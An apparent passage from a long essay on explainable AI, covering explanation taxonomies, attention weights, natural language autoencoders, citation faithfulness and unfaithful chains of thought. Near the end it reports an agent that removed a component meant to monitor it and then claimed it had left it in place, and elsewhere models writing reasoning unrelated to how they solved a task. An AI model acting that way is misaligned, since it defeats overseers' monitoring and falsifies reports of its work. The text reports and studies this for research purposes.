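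Other studies have looked for self-knowledge more directly. In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from examples of it. The first model's predictions were better, but only on simple tasks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into Claude models while they were running and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Knowledge of its own habits can't explain this result, because the researcher chose the concept and it appeared nowhere in the text.

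Models seem to have some access to their own internal states, but it is unreliable. Detecting an inserted concept is also much easier than reporting which of many ordinary influences decided an answer. A model could correctly report that it usually gives income more weight than debt, and even detect an inserted concept, without being able to identify what made it refuse a particular applicant.

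## Cases that fit more than one kind

When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of Texas, they explained the model's computation, and they did so after Anthropic had trained the model. Their account was therefore both a model explanation and a post hoc explanation. This is awkward for anyone who treats data, model and post hoc explanation as three separate kinds. The objection runs:

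1. The members of a division should be alternatives, so they have to answer the same question.
2. "Data" and "model" answer the question of what someone is explaining.
3. "Post hoc" answers the question of when or how they explain it.
4. Every explanation is about something and comes from some time, so one explanation can be post hoc and also about the data or the model.
5. The three are therefore not alternatives.

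A library that sorted its books into history, science and paperbacks would have the same trouble with a paperback about the Romans.

### IBM's taxonomy and a defence of the division

IBM avoided this overlap in AI Explainability 360, a free toolkit of explanation methods, by treating post hoc explanation as a way of explaining a model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents the toolkit's taxonomy as a decision tree. Users choose between a fixed explanation and one they can question further, then between understanding data and understanding a model. If they choose a model, they also choose between explaining one output and explaining the whole model, and between a directly interpretable model and a post hoc explanation.

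The tree also has awkward cases, because it separates direct from post hoc explanations only for models. Methods that find influential training examples therefore go under "model", although they give users information about the data. ProtoDash, which picks out representative examples, appears under "data" when it summarises a dataset and under "model" when it finds past borrowers who resemble an applicant.

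One can reply that the original division follows the order in which people build AI systems, with stages before, during and after training. Ali and colleagues use "model explainability" for the design of understandable models, so their data, model and post hoc axes overlap much less than the names suggest. The code of IBM's toolkit also groups its methods by the stage at which a developer would use them, with separate sections for data, interpretable models and post hoc methods.

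Arya and colleagues' own examples count against the reply's further claim that the division matches the needs of different audiences. They describe a loan officer who wants to see similar past cases, an applicant who wants to know what to change, and a bank executive who wants to understand the model's overall behaviour. In IBM's tree, the suggested routes for all three go through "model" and "post hoc". Their needs differ in whether the explanation covers one decision or many, and in what form it should take.

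The division into model, data and post hoc explanation is therefore a reasonable way for developers to plan their work, but a poor guide for someone dealing with a finished system. Almost every explanation she gets of it will be post hoc, so she learns little from that label.

### Four questions to ask instead

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 surveys and separated the thing to be explained, the component that explains it and the recipient. The first two of these, together with timing and a test of truth, give four questions that apply to any explanation:

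1. What does it explain?
2. When does someone or something produce it?
3. Who or what produces it?
4. What would show it to be false?

The last question is easy to leave out. For example, *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation mathematically in terms of sentences in a formal language and their interpretations, but doesn't require the sentences to be true of the model.

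| Case | What it explains | When | Who or what produces it | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours named by a classifier | The computation and the training cases it used | With the output | The model | Other cases were closer |
| Concepts reported by a bottleneck model | The last step of the computation | With the output | The model | The reported values depend on something other than the concepts |
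| Attention weights | How much a layer drew on each word | With the output | The model, with a person to interpret them | Disputed |
| Influence scores | The effect of training examples on an output | After training | A separate program | Retraining gives a different effect |
| A traced circuit | The computation | After training | Researchers, often with a replacement model | Changes to the original model don't have the predicted effects |
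| Text from a natural language autoencoder | What one internal state contains | After training | Altered copies of the model | No complete test yet |
| A citation in an answer | Where a statement came from | Before, with or after the answer | The language model or a search program | The page played no part in producing the statement |

Influence scores and traced circuits are both post hoc, but influence scores identify the training records that affected an output, while traced circuits identify the calculation that produced it. One method can fail where the other succeeds. For example, an auditor could correctly identify the records that lowered an applicant's score without knowing which calculation turned her details into that score.

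### Nearest neighbours and concept bottlenecks

Suppose a lender uses a nearest-neighbour classifier and refuses an applicant because two of the three most similar past borrowers defaulted. This reason describes the whole computation and identifies the training cases behind it, so it seems to be both a model explanation and a data explanation.

A record can be used to compute a decision without affecting the outcome. Suppose a lender refuses a loan because two of the three most similar past borrowers defaulted. If the lender deletes the record of the one who repaid, the fourth most similar borrower takes his place, but at least two of the three are still defaulters and the refusal stands. If it deletes one of the defaulters, the decision changes only if the fourth borrower repaid. If the fourth borrower also defaulted, deleting any one of the three records would leave the decision unchanged.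 The list of similar borrowers also doesn't explain why the lender kept those loans on file.

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates some concepts people can understand, then calculates its output from those estimates alone. Imagine one that reads bank statements and estimates the probability that an applicant has a steady income and the probability that she saves regularly:

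score = (50 × steady income) + (50 × regular saving)

Two applicants have equally steady incomes and equally regular savings, but one lives in a town and the other in a village. The network gives the town applicant 0.84 for steady income and 0.80 for regular savings, for a score of 82. It gives the villager 0.80 and 0.76, for a score of 78. The pass mark is 80, so only the town applicant passes. The network has learned from past defaults to lower both estimates slightly for villagers, so the estimates reflect where applicants live as well as their finances. Researchers call this concept leakage.

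A model can be intrinsically interpretable in its last step and opaque in the step before it. Anyone can check the lender's final sum, which is exact. But the explanation "we refused you because your income looked less steady" is false, because the refused applicant's income was just as steady as the other applicant's. The lender could test whether the address affects the estimates by changing only the address on a statement. It could also replace the estimates with correct yes-or-no answers, which would give both applicants 100.

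### The dispute over attention weights

In an attention layer, the model combines information from different words using weights that add up to 1:

combined information = Σ αᵢvᵢ

Here αᵢ is the weight on word i and vᵢ is the information the layer takes from it. The weights come from the model's own computation, and many researchers have presented the highest-weighted words as the reason for an output.

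Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged this practice. In the networks they studied, attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and they found very different weights that produced almost the same output. If a film review contains "superb" and "excellent", for instance, and the layer takes the same information from each, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give exactly the same result as weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

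In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input, without showing that a trained model would produce them. They also argued that a second explanation refutes the first only if explanations have to be unique. When they trained whole models to use different weights, those weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original ones. On some datasets, they found that equal weights for every word worked about as well as the learned ones, so the learned weights could hardly explain much there.

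Part of this dispute disappears once each side specifies what the attention weights are supposed to explain. They are an exact record of how one layer mixed its inputs. But "the model classified the review as positive because of the word 'superb'" is a feature attribution, which someone has to test by changing the word and rerunning the model. The rest of the dispute is about which test should count. An alternative set of weights that the model would never use seems a weak refutation of the claim that the actual weights give the reason for an output.

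### Turning internal activity into English

Natural language autoencoders are harder to classify. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic as a way to read activations, the lists of numbers that represent a language model's internal state. The method uses two altered copies of the model:

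1. A "verbalizer" receives an activation in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it.
2. A "reconstructor" reads only this text and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training rewards the pair for making the difference between the two activations small.

The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

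If guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the autoencoder gives 3, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some pairs drifted into garbled text while their FVE rose. The researchers prevented this by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, and by penalising it for moving too far from that style.

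The autoencoder's text has led to discoveries that other methods confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the text suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not, and found them. An explanation of the model's internal state therefore led to one involving its training data. These examples are a likely cause, but only retraining the model without them would confirm it.

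In another test, the researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. An attribution graph supported this.

The details are much less reliable. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the text was right about general topics around 64% of the time but about specific quotes or numbers only 24%. These figures are for claims about what the model had read, which researchers can check against the original passage. They can't check claims about what the model believes this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. They also warn that the verbalizer is itself a black box and could infer things that the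 activation doesn't contain. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was less cautious, with the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a text description is the wrong test of whether the description is true. Reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but an inaccurate description can do that too. For example, a cloakroom ticket that reads "the doctor's coat" can lead the attendant to the right coat even if its owner is a dentist.

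Šekrst and Geld apply the same criticism to an experiment that looks like strong evidence. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the verbalizer's text to say that even numbers were penalised, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which they took as evidence that the text had captured its belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice, but point out that the edit could have had the same effect by changing a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The original behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and apparently couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public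 service.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. The test used the reconstructor of one publicly released autoencoder as the judge, with access to the real activation. The reconstructor selected the correct activation's text over text about other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same text with one claim made false, it selected the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing.

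Denamganaï's experiment has a weakness, because it treated the verbalizer's own text as the true account, and such text often contains errors. It still supports Šekrst and Geld's main point. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also supports it, because extended training made autoencoders worse at some of the auditing tasks. Bazzani and Mossing's improved autoencoders made fewer false claims.

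Researchers also need to say which kind of truth they are testing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses "faithfulness" only for whether individual claims match the content of an activation, and explicitly excludes whether they describe what the model goes on to compute. An activation could contain "the applicant lives in a village" although the model never uses it. Text that reported this would describe the activation correctly but would be wrong as an explanation of why the model refused her a loan. For now, such text is best treated as a source of hypotheses.

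### Citations that support an answer without having produced it

Many AI systems search a collection of documents, pass the results to a language model and ask it to cite them in its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A reader can take a citation as evidence that the statement is true or as a report of where the model got it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate these meanings. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful only if three conditions hold:

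- the system retrieved the document and gave it to the model;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned it in training and then found a document to support it, which they call post-rationalization. The answer and the citation look the same in both cases.

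When the model answers from memory, the true explanation of its statement is in its training data. The cited page may have been part of that data, in which case the model learned from it during training, not during this search. A reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital can simply open the page, but where the answer came from matters to someone who plans to correct the page and expects the system's answer to change.

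The timing of a citation can show that it is unfaithful. Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting documents, so those documents can't have influenced the answer. Citations that a model writes along with its answer may be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained for this kind of work:

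1. They gave it questions that people had really asked, each with five Wikipedia passages, and collected its cited answers.
2. They took a short phrase that the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
3. They asked the question again and counted how often the model cited the altered document for that phrase.

The added phrase, usually two to four tokens long, gave the document no new facts to support the answer. If the model cited the document anyway, it had probably matched words instead of using the content.

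| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract says that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness, which is easy to misread. The figure is how often Command R+ cited one type of doctored document. The experiment didn't measure what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

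The experiment also differs from the Berlin example because the doctored documents didn't properly support the phrases, so these citations were incorrect as well as unfaithful. The results make it plausible, but don't prove, that the model also matches words when it cites a document that does support its answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text didn't change how the model found its answer, and that they examined only one model.

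A more direct test is to change the relevant fact in the cited document and check whether the answer changes. If Hamburg replaces Berlin in the document and the model still answers "Berlin" while citing it, the new citation is wrong. But the original citation may still have been faithful, because the model may have relied on the document at first and turned to memory only when the two conflicted. Deleting the document raises the same problem. Researchers could rule out memory by using invented facts that the model can't have learned in training, but that would show only that the model can use documents when it has no alternative.

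### Two attempts at a better scheme

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have solved much the same mathematical problem in feature attribution, data attribution and component attribution. All three give scores to things that might have affected an output. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, data attribution scores training examples, and component attribution scores parts of the model.

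| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change one and compare | Cover part of an image | Leave-one-out retraining | Alter a neuron's activity |
| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Measure slopes | Plain gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear formula | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

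Methods for the different kinds of explanation share faults as well as techniques, so a researcher who has met a problem in one field can look for it in the others. For example, removing one thing at a time can miss the effect of a word that appears twice in a question, a fact that appears in two training records, or a circuit component with a backup. The amount of computation differs greatly, because removing an input feature requires running the finished model again, while removing a training example exactly requires training a new model.

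The scores measure different things, even though the mathematics is similar. In the first imaginary loan decision, the missed payment took 8 points off the applicant's score, and the badly kept branch records accounted for 3 of those points. Both numbers are right, but adding them would count the same 3 points twice. The first describes how her score would change if her form were different, and the second describes how it would change if the lender had trained the model on different loans.

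Zhang and colleagues' framework describes attribution well, but it also leaves out other parts of explanation because it covers only scores. A neuron's score can show that the neuron mattered without showing what it computed, and a training record's score can't show why the lender kept the record.

Paterakis and colleagues widen the subject by calling for explanations of six parts of the workflow: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, its quality and the way the system communicates with users. They match these to domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, and provide a bank of 112 questions, compared with 20 in Ali and colleagues' survey. The longer list includes questions that the older division neglects, such as how well the model performs.

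An influence score is hard to place in a scheme based on stages, because it describes the training data but comes from the finished model. Such a scheme is also more useful for deciding where to look for an explanation than for judging whether the explanation is true.

Paterakis and colleagues propose that an AI agent, built on a language model, should run the explanation tools and put the results into words suited to each user. This would help people who can't read a table of SHAP scores, but the agent is another explainer that can make mistakes. If it turned the refused applicant's SHAP score of +2 for debt into "your debt helped your application", the score would be correct, but the wording could persuade her not to pay the debt off. Someone would have to check the agent's wording as well as the score.

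## When a correct answer comes with a wrong explanation

NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021) distinguishes decision accuracy from explanation accuracy and notes that either can hold without the other. People who know that an answer is right may trust whatever explanation comes with it, or they may reject a good answer after spotting a mistake in its explanation.

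Suppose a refusal is correct if the applicant's true details score below 80. The first imaginary lender's refusal letter could then fit any of four combinations.

| | The letter gives the lender's actual sum | The letter blames her address, which the formula ignores |
|---|---|---|
| She earns £28,000 and scores 72 | Correct decision, accurate explanation | Correct decision, inaccurate explanation |
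| She earns £38,000, but a clerk typed £28,000 | Wrong decision, accurate explanation | Wrong decision, inaccurate explanation |

An accurate explanation may be most valuable when the decision is wrong. If the letter lists her income as £28,000, she can see the clerk's mistake and correct it, but she couldn't find that mistake from a letter about her address.

Phillips and colleagues don't require an accurate explanation to be complete. In their example, a neuroscience professor describes the same finding in detail to a colleague and much more simply to her parents. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much an explanation can omit before it becomes inaccurate.

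### Three meanings of "wrong"

People call an explanation wrong for different reasons, and each calls for a different check.

| What is wrong | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation misdescribes the computation | A model that estimated a sum writes that it carried the one | Change the input or the model's internal activity |
| The explanation accurately reports a bad reason | A heat map correctly shows that a classifier recognised a horse by a caption | Ask an expert, or try photographs without the caption |
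| The explanation's content is false or doesn't support the answer | A worked solution includes 20 ÷ 3 = 5 but ends with the right number | Check the facts and the logic |

An explanation is inaccurate in NIST's sense only if it misdescribes the model's computation. A worked solution that includes 20 ÷ 3 = 5 could accurately record a mistake that the model made and later recovered from. An explanation can also misdescribe what the model did even if every statement in it is true.

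### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of Texas, also traced how it added 36 and 59. They found that the model worked along parallel paths:

1. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for numbers close to 36 and 59 led to features for sums near 92.
2. Another path found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for that pair, which worked like an entry in a memorised addition table. It indicated a sum ending in 5.
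3. The model combined the results. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The arithmetic in this explanation is correct and proves that the answer is 95. The explanation is also partly right about the model, which did use the 6 and the 9 to find the final 5. But the researchers found no carrying, and the 9 in 95 came from the estimate.

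Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating human writing, in which people describe the method they learned at school, but learns to do sums as training adjusts its parameters towards right answers. This process doesn't require the model's method to match the one in textbooks.

According to the Italian news site TecnoAndroid, an editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence* argues that readers can't assume a model's written chain of thought reflects how it reached its conclusion, even when the steps are coherent and the answer is right.

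TecnoAndroid describes a thought experiment from researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. A person solving a problem at a whiteboard loses her memory every ten seconds but can write down one word before each loss. The words help her reach the solution, but none records the thinking she did in the ten seconds before writing it. The comparison with a language model exaggerates a little, because the model can also draw on its internal activity from earlier tokens. But it shows how text can help produce an answer without describing the process that produced it.

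Recent models can also deliberately write reasoning text that is unrelated to the task. TecnoAndroid reports on evaluations from September 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to follow restrictions on what it wrote in its reasoning. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It could even describe an everyday scene, apparently unrelated to the question, and still answer correctly, so a reader would learn very little from the scene about how the model solved the problem.

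### Right answers for bad reasons

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. A psychologist discovered that Hans was watching the questioner, who moved slightly without meaning to when the taps reached the right number. If the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually failed.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) named a type of machine learning failure after the horse Clever Hans in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They made heat maps for a classifier that recognised horses in a standard collection of photographs. The maps highlighted a source tag, a line of text that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the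 classifier labelled the car a horse.

The heat map correctly showed that the classifier relied on the wrong features, so "right for the wrong reasons" describes a fault in the model in this case, rather than in the explanation. A map that highlighted the horse's head would have been more reassuring, but it would have been false and would have hidden the problem.

In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) describe a medical version of this failure in neural networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images often came from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also helped to predict the diagnosis. The networks relied on features such as text markers on the images. They looked accurate on X-rays from the same sources as their training data but did much worse on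 images from other hospitals.

Whether a reason is bad depends on the intended use. The source tag was evidence of a horse within that collection, so someone who only wanted to sort those photographs could have used it. But a hospital wants diagnoses that stay accurate after it buys a new X-ray machine.

Heat maps don't reliably catch such problems. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to depend on artefacts they had added to the images. The post hoc methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution methods also sometimes highlighted an artefact that the model did not use. Lapuschkin and colleagues' source tag was easy to catch because anyone who saw it highlighted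 would recognise it as irrelevant to horses.

### Correct answers with false reasoning

Language models can also support a right answer with false statements. The Decoder's *Wait a minute! Researchers say AI's "chains of thought" are not signs* describes a position paper in which Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argues that such cases are easy to find. The group cites experiments in which some models trained on deliberately nonsensical or incorrect intermediate steps did better than models trained on coherent ones. If training rewards only the final answer, the steps can help the model without making sense to a reader.

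In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025), Jiang, Xu and colleagues tried to produce right answers with wrong reasoning on purpose. Their method, MATCHA, makes small changes to a question:

1. A model answers the question and then writes out reasoning for its answer.
2. If the answer is correct, the researchers insert random tokens into the question, about a fifth as many as it already contains.
3. They replace some of these with tokens that should change the reasoning as much as possible but the answer as little as possible.
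4. They run the model again. One language model checks that the altered question keeps its meaning, and another judges whether the new reasoning is still correct.

To choose the replacements, the researchers try to increase

(change in the reasoning) − λ × (change in the answer)

where each change measures how far the model's token probabilities move from the original ones, and λ adjusts for the different lengths of the two parts of the text.

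In one question, Joan had nine balloons, Sally had five and Jessica had two, and the task was to find the total. After the researchers added meaningless text, a small DeepSeek model still gave the correct answer, 16. But its reasoning counted a fragment of the added text as a fourth child with two balloons, and reached 18. It then generated text saying that 18 didn't match the answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models with seven or eight billion parameters on two sets of arithmetic problems and one of common-sense questions. For Llama 3 8B, the results for questions it had originally answered correctly were, on average:

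| After the researchers altered the question | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct reasoning | 56.1% |
| Correct answer, wrong reasoning | 13.7% |
| Wrong answer | 30.2% |

About one in five of the answers that remained correct had wrong reasoning. Across the five models, the share in the middle row ranged from 3.7% to 13.7%, and from 5.8% to 15.2% when the researchers slightly changed the numbers that represent the words inside the model rather than the words themselves.

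Much of this effect doesn't depend on choosing the tokens carefully. On one set of arithmetic problems, random tokens gave Llama 3 8B a rate of 10.0%, compared with 14.7% for MATCHA. Jiang and colleagues present the effect as evidence about chains of thought, but their models had to answer before writing any reasoning, so the reasoning could not have produced the answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can fail to justify their own right answers, but weak evidence about reasoning that a model writes first and then uses. Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that makes mistakes, to judge the reasoning.

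Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for flawed explanations without altering the questions. In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, they gave GPT-4 with Vision the Image Challenge from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a multiple-choice quiz in which doctors diagnose a condition from a picture. The model chose the right option 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians. But 35.5% of its rationales for correct answers contained a flaw, and 27.2% contained the most common one, a mistake about what the image showed.

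Newer models probably describe images better, so the 35.5% figure is out of date. The study still gives a good reason to grade the explanation as well as the answer. The model did as well as a physician on the usual score, but a doctor who relied on its description of a patient's scan would often have misunderstood the patient's condition.

### Correct answers that came from a planted hint

The hint experiments described earlier mostly steered models towards wrong answers. In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie supplied the right answer instead. They gave six open models 450 science, arithmetic and yes/no questions, once normally and once with the correct answer added to the prompt as the user's guess. The guess raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points, but never to 100%.

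The researchers then took 30 cases per model in which the answer had changed from wrong to right. One of them read all 180 chains of thought and put each into one of three groups:

- The chain acknowledged the guess, for example by checking the working against it.
- The chain left out the guess but gave a logically valid route to the answer.
- The chain left out the guess and was incoherent, irrelevant or incorrect.

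Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the chains left out the guess, and 36% to 59% of those were logically valid. These percentages imply that, across the six models, seven chains mentioned the guess, 87 left it out but were valid, and 86 left it out and were invalid.

The 87 valid chains are the troubling ones, because a teacher would give them full marks. In the other 86, a careful reader could have seen that the reasoning didn't work, even though the answer was right.

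Zaman and Srivastava's objection that an incomplete chain isn't necessarily unfaithful applies here too, since a model that works backwards from a suggested answer may really go through the steps it writes down. The guess also may not have determined the answer every time. In a similar experiment, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, 2026) took problems that models had failed at first but solved with a hint, and had the models try them again without it. The models solved 59% of them. Richards and colleagues avoided this random variation because their models always gave the same response to the same prompt. But they compared only prompts with the correct guess and prompts with no guess, so any extra sentence might have changed some of the answers.

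Richards and colleagues write that their method shows valid but incomplete explanations exist, and that nobody can currently measure how common such explanations are when no one has planted anything. They don't claim that 90% of ordinary explanations leave out something decisive.

One suggested remedy is to rely less on what a model writes about its work and more on a record of what it did. If a system answers a question by running searches and calculations, software can log each one accurately. The log won't explain why the model chose those searches, but it can expose a false account of what the model did. TecnoAndroid describes an incident that OpenAI reported in October 2026, in which a GPT-6 Astra agent that was editing code removed a component meant to monitor it, then stated that it had left the component in place. A record of the edits would show that the statement was false.

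### Unfaithful reasoning is more common behind wrong answers

Models' explanations seem less likely to reflect how they reached their answers when those answers are wrong, although experiments that look only at correct answers can give the opposite impression. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) contains more than 1,000 chains of thought from four language models, on questions from four subject areas. Human annotators judged whether each chain reflected how the model had reached its answer, and marked the steps that supported their verdict. In July 2026, Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed these judgements separately for right and wrong answers.

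| | Faithful chains | Unfaithful chains | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 682 | 107 | 13.6% |
| Wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 45.3% |

Of the 340 unfaithful chains, 233 (69%) came with wrong answers, which is the source of the claim that nearly 70% of unfaithful reasoning occurs when models are wrong. The annotators considered most chains with wrong answers faithful, so these chains usually showed the mistaken reasoning that led to the answer. The claim therefore doesn't mean that 70% of wrong answers have unfaithful reasoning.

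A correct answer is therefore some evidence of a faithful explanation, but about one correct answer in seven came with an unfaithful one. The gap between 13.6% and 45.3% may also overstate the real difference. Angdembay and colleagues point out that the annotators could probably see whether the answer was right, and people may be quicker to distrust the reasoning behind a wrong answer. The annotators could not observe the models' computations, so they judged faithfulness by reading the explanations. That method would have failed on the 87 valid chains in the planted-answer experiment.

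The published rates for correct answers differ so much because the researchers counted different faults in different cases.

| Study | What counted as wrong | Which answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | A flaw in the rationale | Correct answers in a medical image quiz | 35.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reasoning that a language model judged incorrect | Answers that were correct before the question changed | 3.7–15.2%, by model and method |
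| Richards and colleagues | No mention of a planted answer | Answers that went from wrong to right | 90–100%, by model |
| Angdembay and colleagues | Reasoning that annotators judged unfaithful | All correct answers in the collection | 13.6% |

Angdembay and colleagues also measured how well automatic tests find the unfaithful chains. They scored each test by the chance that it rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5. A language model given the question and the chain, but not the correct answer, scored 0.83 when the answers were right and 0.68 when they were wrong.

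A standard test that removes steps did worse than guessing. It deletes one step of the chain at a time and calculates

dependence = (1/T) Σ |P(answer, given the whole chain) − P(answer, given the chain without step i)|

where T is the number of steps and P is the probability that the model assigns to its final answer. Researchers usually take high dependence as a sign of faithfulness, because the answer seems to rest on the written steps. Yet for correct answers, the chains that annotators judged faithful averaged 0.230 and those they judged unfaithful averaged 0.405. Used as intended, the test scored 0.33.

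Angdembay and colleagues plausibly suggest that deleting a step makes little difference when a model can solve the problem, because it can fill in the step itself. It can't do this when it has built an argument around an answer it couldn't have found alone. The same reasoning could explain why, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports, deleting half of a model's reasoning steps barely reduces its performance. However, Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, warned that the steps may not be linked to the final output.

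### Does a correct answer make its explanation unimportant?

One could reply that wrong explanations don't matter as long as the answers are right. Written out, the argument is:

1. The answer is correct.
2. The user needs only this answer.
3. An explanation is useful only as a way of getting a correct answer.
4. A wrong explanation of a correct answer therefore does no harm.

A wrong explanation is sometimes harmless. If a shopper asks a model to add 36 and 59, and it gives the right total but falsely says that it carried the one, the shopper can still check the total on a calculator and loses nothing.

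The argument is weaker when the user can't tell whether the answer is correct. Researchers who mark a medical quiz have the answers, but a doctor with a new patient doesn't, and may read the rationale to decide whether to believe the diagnosis. The explanation is then part of her evidence for the first premise. If it misdescribes the scan, she may reject a correct diagnosis or learn to accept rationales she has no good reason to trust.

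The second premise fails for anyone who will use the system again. The COVID-19 networks used text markers on the X-rays to make their diagnoses. This made no difference to the many patients they diagnosed correctly, but it mattered at the next hospital, where the X-rays had different markers.

Even Haiku's harmless explanation about carrying could mislead someone in this way. Forgetting to carry is the usual mistake with the school method, so a user who believed the explanation would expect the model to get 32 + 57 right, since there is nothing to carry. But if the model estimated the sum at 83 and relied only on the two paths, it would answer 79 instead of 89, because 79 is the closest number to 83 that ends in 9. A user who knew how the model actually adds could foresee this error.

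**Learning from the system.** The third premise overlooks people who want to learn from the explanation. Which errors harm them depends on what they want to learn. A pupil who asks Haiku how to add 36 and 59 gets a method that works, which is just as useful to her even if the model didn't use it. The same explanation misleads an engineer who wants to know how language models add. A solution that includes 20 ÷ 3 = 5 teaches the pupil wrong arithmetic, even if it records exactly what the model did.

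Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of harm in *Don't Be Fooled: The Misinformation Effect of Explanations in Human-AI Collaboration*. In their study, 160 people made decisions with help from an AI system that sometimes gave correct advice with an incorrect explanation. Participants picked up faulty reasoning from these explanations and did worse when they later carried out the task without the system. The incorrect explanations also made people and the system perform worse together. A company that judged the system only by whether its advice was correct would have missed both effects.

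The effect may depend on what people already know. For *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) asked 136 people to identify bird species with an AI system whose explanations could be wrong even when its advice was right. They also varied how assertively the system phrased its explanations. Incorrect explanations and participants' expertise both affected how much participants relied on the advice and how well they did with it. This makes sense, because a beginner is less likely than an experienced birdwatcher to notice that an explanation describes the wrong beak, and may misidentify the next bird by relying on that description.

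In both studies, the researchers decided which explanations would be wrong, so the results show how such explanations can affect people, but not how often real systems produce them.

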